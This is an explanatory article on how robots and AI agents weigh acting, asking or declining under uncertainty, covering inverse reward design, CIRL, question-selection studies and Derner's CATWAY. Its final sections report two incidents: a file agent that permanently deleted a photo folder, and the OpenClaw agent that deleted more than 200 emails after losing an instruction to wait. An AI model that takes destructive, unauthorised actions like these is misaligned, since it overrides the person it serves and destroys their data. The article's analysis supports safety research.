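|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 70% | Above 70% |
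| Losing a keepsake costs 10 | Below 5% | 5% to 70% | Above 70% |
| Losing a keepsake costs 1,000 | Below 0.05% | 0.05% to 70% | Above 70% |
| A question costs 1 | Below 1% | 1% to 20% | Above 20% |
| A question costs 1.5 | Below 1.2% | Never | Above 1.2% |
| Setting aside is free | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 50% | Above 50% |

The value of a keepsake affects only how sure the robot must be before it bins something. The choice between asking and setting aside depends on how annoying the owner finds questions. At p = 5%, asking remains best as long as the penalty for losing a keepsake is more than 10 points and the penalty for a question is less than 1.15, so the owner needs only rough estimates of both.

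### Treating the written reward as evidence

The robot still needs a set of possible rewards and their probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get them from the reward that the designer wrote. Their method, inverse reward design, uses the same model of a fallible designer as Ratner and colleagues, and works back from the written reward to what the designer probably wanted:

P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(intended reward) × exp(βR) / Z

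R is the intended return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test rooms, and β again sets how reliable the designer is. Z sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z stops the method from favouring rewards that give everything a high score.

Suppose the test room contained a phone but no ticket stubs, and the written reward makes the robot leave the phone alone. Binning the phone would lose 5 points if someone uses it and gain 1 if it is junk. With β = 1 and only two rewards to choose from, a designer who wants the phone kept has a 99% chance of writing the reward that spares it, while a designer who wants it gone has a 27% chance. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the phone should stay, the written reward raises that estimate to 79%.

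The same calculation gives no information about the stub. In a room without stubs, a reward for binning them and a reward for sparing them produce identical behaviour, so the designer could have written either one by accident. The chance that a stub is a keepsake therefore doesn't change, even if the written reward gives a definite score for binning it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid. The robot was supposed to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but the designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava. Since any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, the inferred rewards gave it different scores. To plan for the worst case, the robot drew a sample of possible rewards, gave each square the lowest score that any of them assigned, and chose the best path on those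 scores. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. A tidying robot whose vision system sorts everything into litter and valuables could mislabel a stub in the same way.

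Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the example room, a robot whose designer had never tested it with candy wrappers would leave them on the floor. The protection also depends on which rewards the robot samples. If 5% of the possible rewards protect stubs and the robot draws 20 rewards, there is a 36% chance that none of them protects stubs.

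The method assumes that the candidates include a reward close to the intended one, and that designers' errors are random, not systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the best use of the remaining uncertainty would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed in 2016, models the problem as a two-player game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person can therefore act partly to teach, for instance by pinning a stub to the noticeboard while the robot is watching, and the robot can act partly to learn, for instance by holding up a stub and waiting for a reaction. The robot needs no separate rule for when to ask, because a question raises the shared reward whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption.

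### Choosing what to ask about

An owner willing to answer a few questions would prefer them to be useful. Suppose the owner guides the robot's arm several times as it carries a mug of coffee to the shelf. The mug stays upright every time, but it passes a vase at 10 centimetres on one trip and 50 on the next. The owner may not care about the distance to the vase, or may care but have been concentrating on the coffee.

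Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this kind of variation to decide what the robot should ask about. Their system measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, then compares that with simulated demonstrations that do or don't take the feature into account. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names any remaining feature that seems neglected, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It learns about the named feature from the new demonstrations and about everything else from the old ones.

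In a study published in May, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Before giving extra demonstrations, they either got no guidance, watched the robot's current attempt or were told which feature the robot was unsure about. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when they were told the feature. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after they watched an attempt.

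Most of the gain seems to have come from how the system weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But naming the feature justifies the weighting, since otherwise the system has no information about what the person was attending to. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and five participants preferred them, the same number as preferred watching an attempt.

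*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with an easier task, in which the robot shows two possible movements and the person picks the better one. The system starts out confident about the features that the person demonstrated well and uncertain about the neglected ones. It then chooses the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most.

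In simulations, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In another study with 12 people, the better starting point and an explanation of what to look at each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. This time the explanations made the task easier. Choosing between movements was also much less physically tiring than guiding the arm, with average ratings of 3.8 and 31.7 from two separate groups of participants.

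Explanations can focus people too narrowly, though. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but results declined as the questions continued. Someone who looks only at the distance to the vase doesn't reveal how much that distance matters compared with keeping the coffee in the mug. One participant said they were unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers also made the task easier for people in both studies by ensuring that the robot always named the right feature. In the October simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard something it had already learned correctly, and it needed more answers to recover.

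### Acting, asking or declining

The robot also needs a rule for when it is holding the stub. Collin and Ayub tested a system that consulted its language model when the probabilities of the small model's two most likely options differed by less than 5 percentage points. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| System | Objects that belonged somewhere | Objects to leave unplaced | All objects |
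|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The language model, Llama 3.3, was better at finding places for objects than at leaving them alone, which it did poorly. Newer models may do better. In the most complicated rooms, the combined system's score for leaving objects unplaced fell to 0.38.

A rule based on the gap between the two probabilities ignores how bad a mistake would be. If the stub has a 95% chance of being rubbish and a 5% chance of being a keepsake, the gap is 90 points, so the robot would bin it without asking, even though it should ask under the earlier calculation.

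Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the rule from costs instead. His system, published in November, decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator fills in a table of losses:

| Action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system picks the action with the lowest average loss. Comparing the first two rows, the robot carries out the instruction rather than asking if

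P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot must be more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear before it acts. If the doubt is about safety, it must be more than 95% sure. An operator can change these thresholds by changing a loss, without retraining anything.

The system estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it is. It combines the results using a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. Derner tested this method on 441 other household instructions with three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step.

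The formula's average loss was 0.277 per instruction, compared with 0.827 for asking the model directly what to do, 0.816 for letting it plan freely, and 0.573 for telling it the losses and asking for the action with the lowest loss. Derner then used the same formula, without refitting it, for an assembly robot and a delivery robot. It was significantly better than those alternatives in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly worse. With the formula, none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new-robot tests was carried out.

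The experiment involved only text, so no robot moved, and a script answered the system's questions. The system also has to query the model eleven times for each decision instead of once.

### Too many questions

An owner might reasonably object that a robot like this would ask too many questions. Derner's system asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, although only about 20% were ambiguous. It carried out 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. The table of losses also includes no penalty for questions about ambiguous instructions. Penalizing every question by 1 point and counting mistakes made after the reply raises the average loss from 0.277 to 0.615.

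Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Suppose a tired owner starts saying yes without looking and lets one keepsake in ten go into the bin. At p = 5%, the average score for asking falls from 0.45 to −0.05, barely better than putting every stub on the shelf.

The robot could collect objects it is unsure about on a tray and ask about them together. If waiting deducts 0.2 points per object and one question covering ten objects deducts 0.5 points in total, the average score at p = 5% rises to 0.70. This assumes the owner can look over ten objects as easily as one, which is plausible for stubs and wrappers but not for a stack of papers. A general answer, such as "I keep concert tickets", saves more questions because the robot can apply it to later stubs. Refusing to act also has a drawback, as Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one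 that refused.

### Confidence that is wrong

The calculation also depends on p, and a robot can get p wrong. If the true chance is 5% and the robot estimates 20%, the error doesn't matter because it asks anyway. If it estimates 0.3%, it bins the stub and does 4.5 points worse on average than if it had asked. So the robot needs to be accurate mainly about objects it is nearly certain are rubbish, and this is difficult to check. If a designer checked 600 binned objects and found no keepsakes, they could be 95% confident only that keepsakes make up less than about 0.5% of what the robot bins. In Derner's tests, no version of the system carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. By the same reasoning, this shows only that each version would carry out fewer than about 2.1% of such instructions.

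Repeated agreement among a language model's answers is weak evidence that they are right. Gemma 4 without reasoning classified 199 of the household instructions as "clear" in all ten votes, and it was wrong about 38 of them, though Derner notes that some of the reference labels are debatable.

Derner shows how sensitive a system that relies on votes alone can be. It adds a small number ν to the count for each of the four categories, so that a unanimous vote doesn't count as certainty. After ten votes for "clear", the probabilities are

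P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

P(each other category) = ν / (10 + 4ν)

With these values, the rule above tells the robot to act only if 10 + ν is greater than 25ν, so ν must be below 0.417. Fitting ν to the household data gave 0.398 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.447 for Gemma 4, both without reasoning. Because of that small difference, when the vote for "clear" was unanimous, the Luna version always carried out the instruction and the Gemma version always asked about it.

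The Gemma version's caution was reasonable for household instructions, where nearly a fifth of the unanimous votes were wrong. With the two new robots, it still asked every time, even though all 42 unanimous votes were right. Adding ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk stopped these unnecessary questions in Derner's tests. A robot that moves to a different kind of home would need new checks, since its earlier error rate may not apply there.

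### Possibilities that nobody listed

All of these methods choose among possibilities that someone has supplied. Merker and colleagues start from a list of features, Derner from four kinds of instruction, and inverse reward design from a set of candidate rewards. If none of the candidates allows for keepsakes, p is zero, binning scores a full point, and the robot has no reason to ask. Further evidence can't raise p, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

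Making binning reversible is a precaution that doesn't depend on p. Suppose the robot puts everything it would throw away into a box, and the owner looks through the box before emptying it and rescues nine out of ten keepsakes. At p = 5%, the average score is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, not counting the time it takes to look. That equals the score for asking, and the box also works for things that neither the designer nor the robot thought of. If the designer included a penalty on irreversible changes, it would push the robot towards using the box.

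A software agent made a mistake of this kind in February 2026. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files, to tidy up his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of photographs, including pictures of children and friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that over 15,000 photographs were deleted.

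Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes from a screenshot the agent's explanation that, while reorganising the photos, it had run a delete command on what its script treated as a separate, empty folder. The command bypassed the computer's trash folder, but Davidov recovered the photos with Apple's help, using an iCloud feature that restores earlier backups. The account comes from Davidov, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists it as an allegation.

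The agent asked about files that hardly mattered but not about the photo folder, because its script treated that folder as empty. Moving the folder to the trash would have protected the photos despite the error, just as the box protects a stub.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, an undated help page, says that Claude needs the user's explicit permission before permanently deleting any file. It warns that this protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer directly by clicking and typing in the user's applications.

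### An instruction to ask that got lost

Later that month, an agent deleted emails despite clear orders to ask first. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she ordered it by instant message to stop, but couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

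The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of a long conversation to make room for more. The real inbox was much larger, and the shortened record no longer included the instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says Yue had already removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive.

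Yue had told the agent to wait in every case, so this failure had little to do with its estimate of which emails mattered. The instruction was only text in the agent's working memory. A permission prompt like Anthropic's avoids that weakness because separate software enforces it, regardless of what is in the model's memory. On a tidying robot, the equivalent could be a bin lid that opens only for recognised litter unless the owner presses a button. The lid would still open for a ticket stub that the vision system had misclassified as litter.
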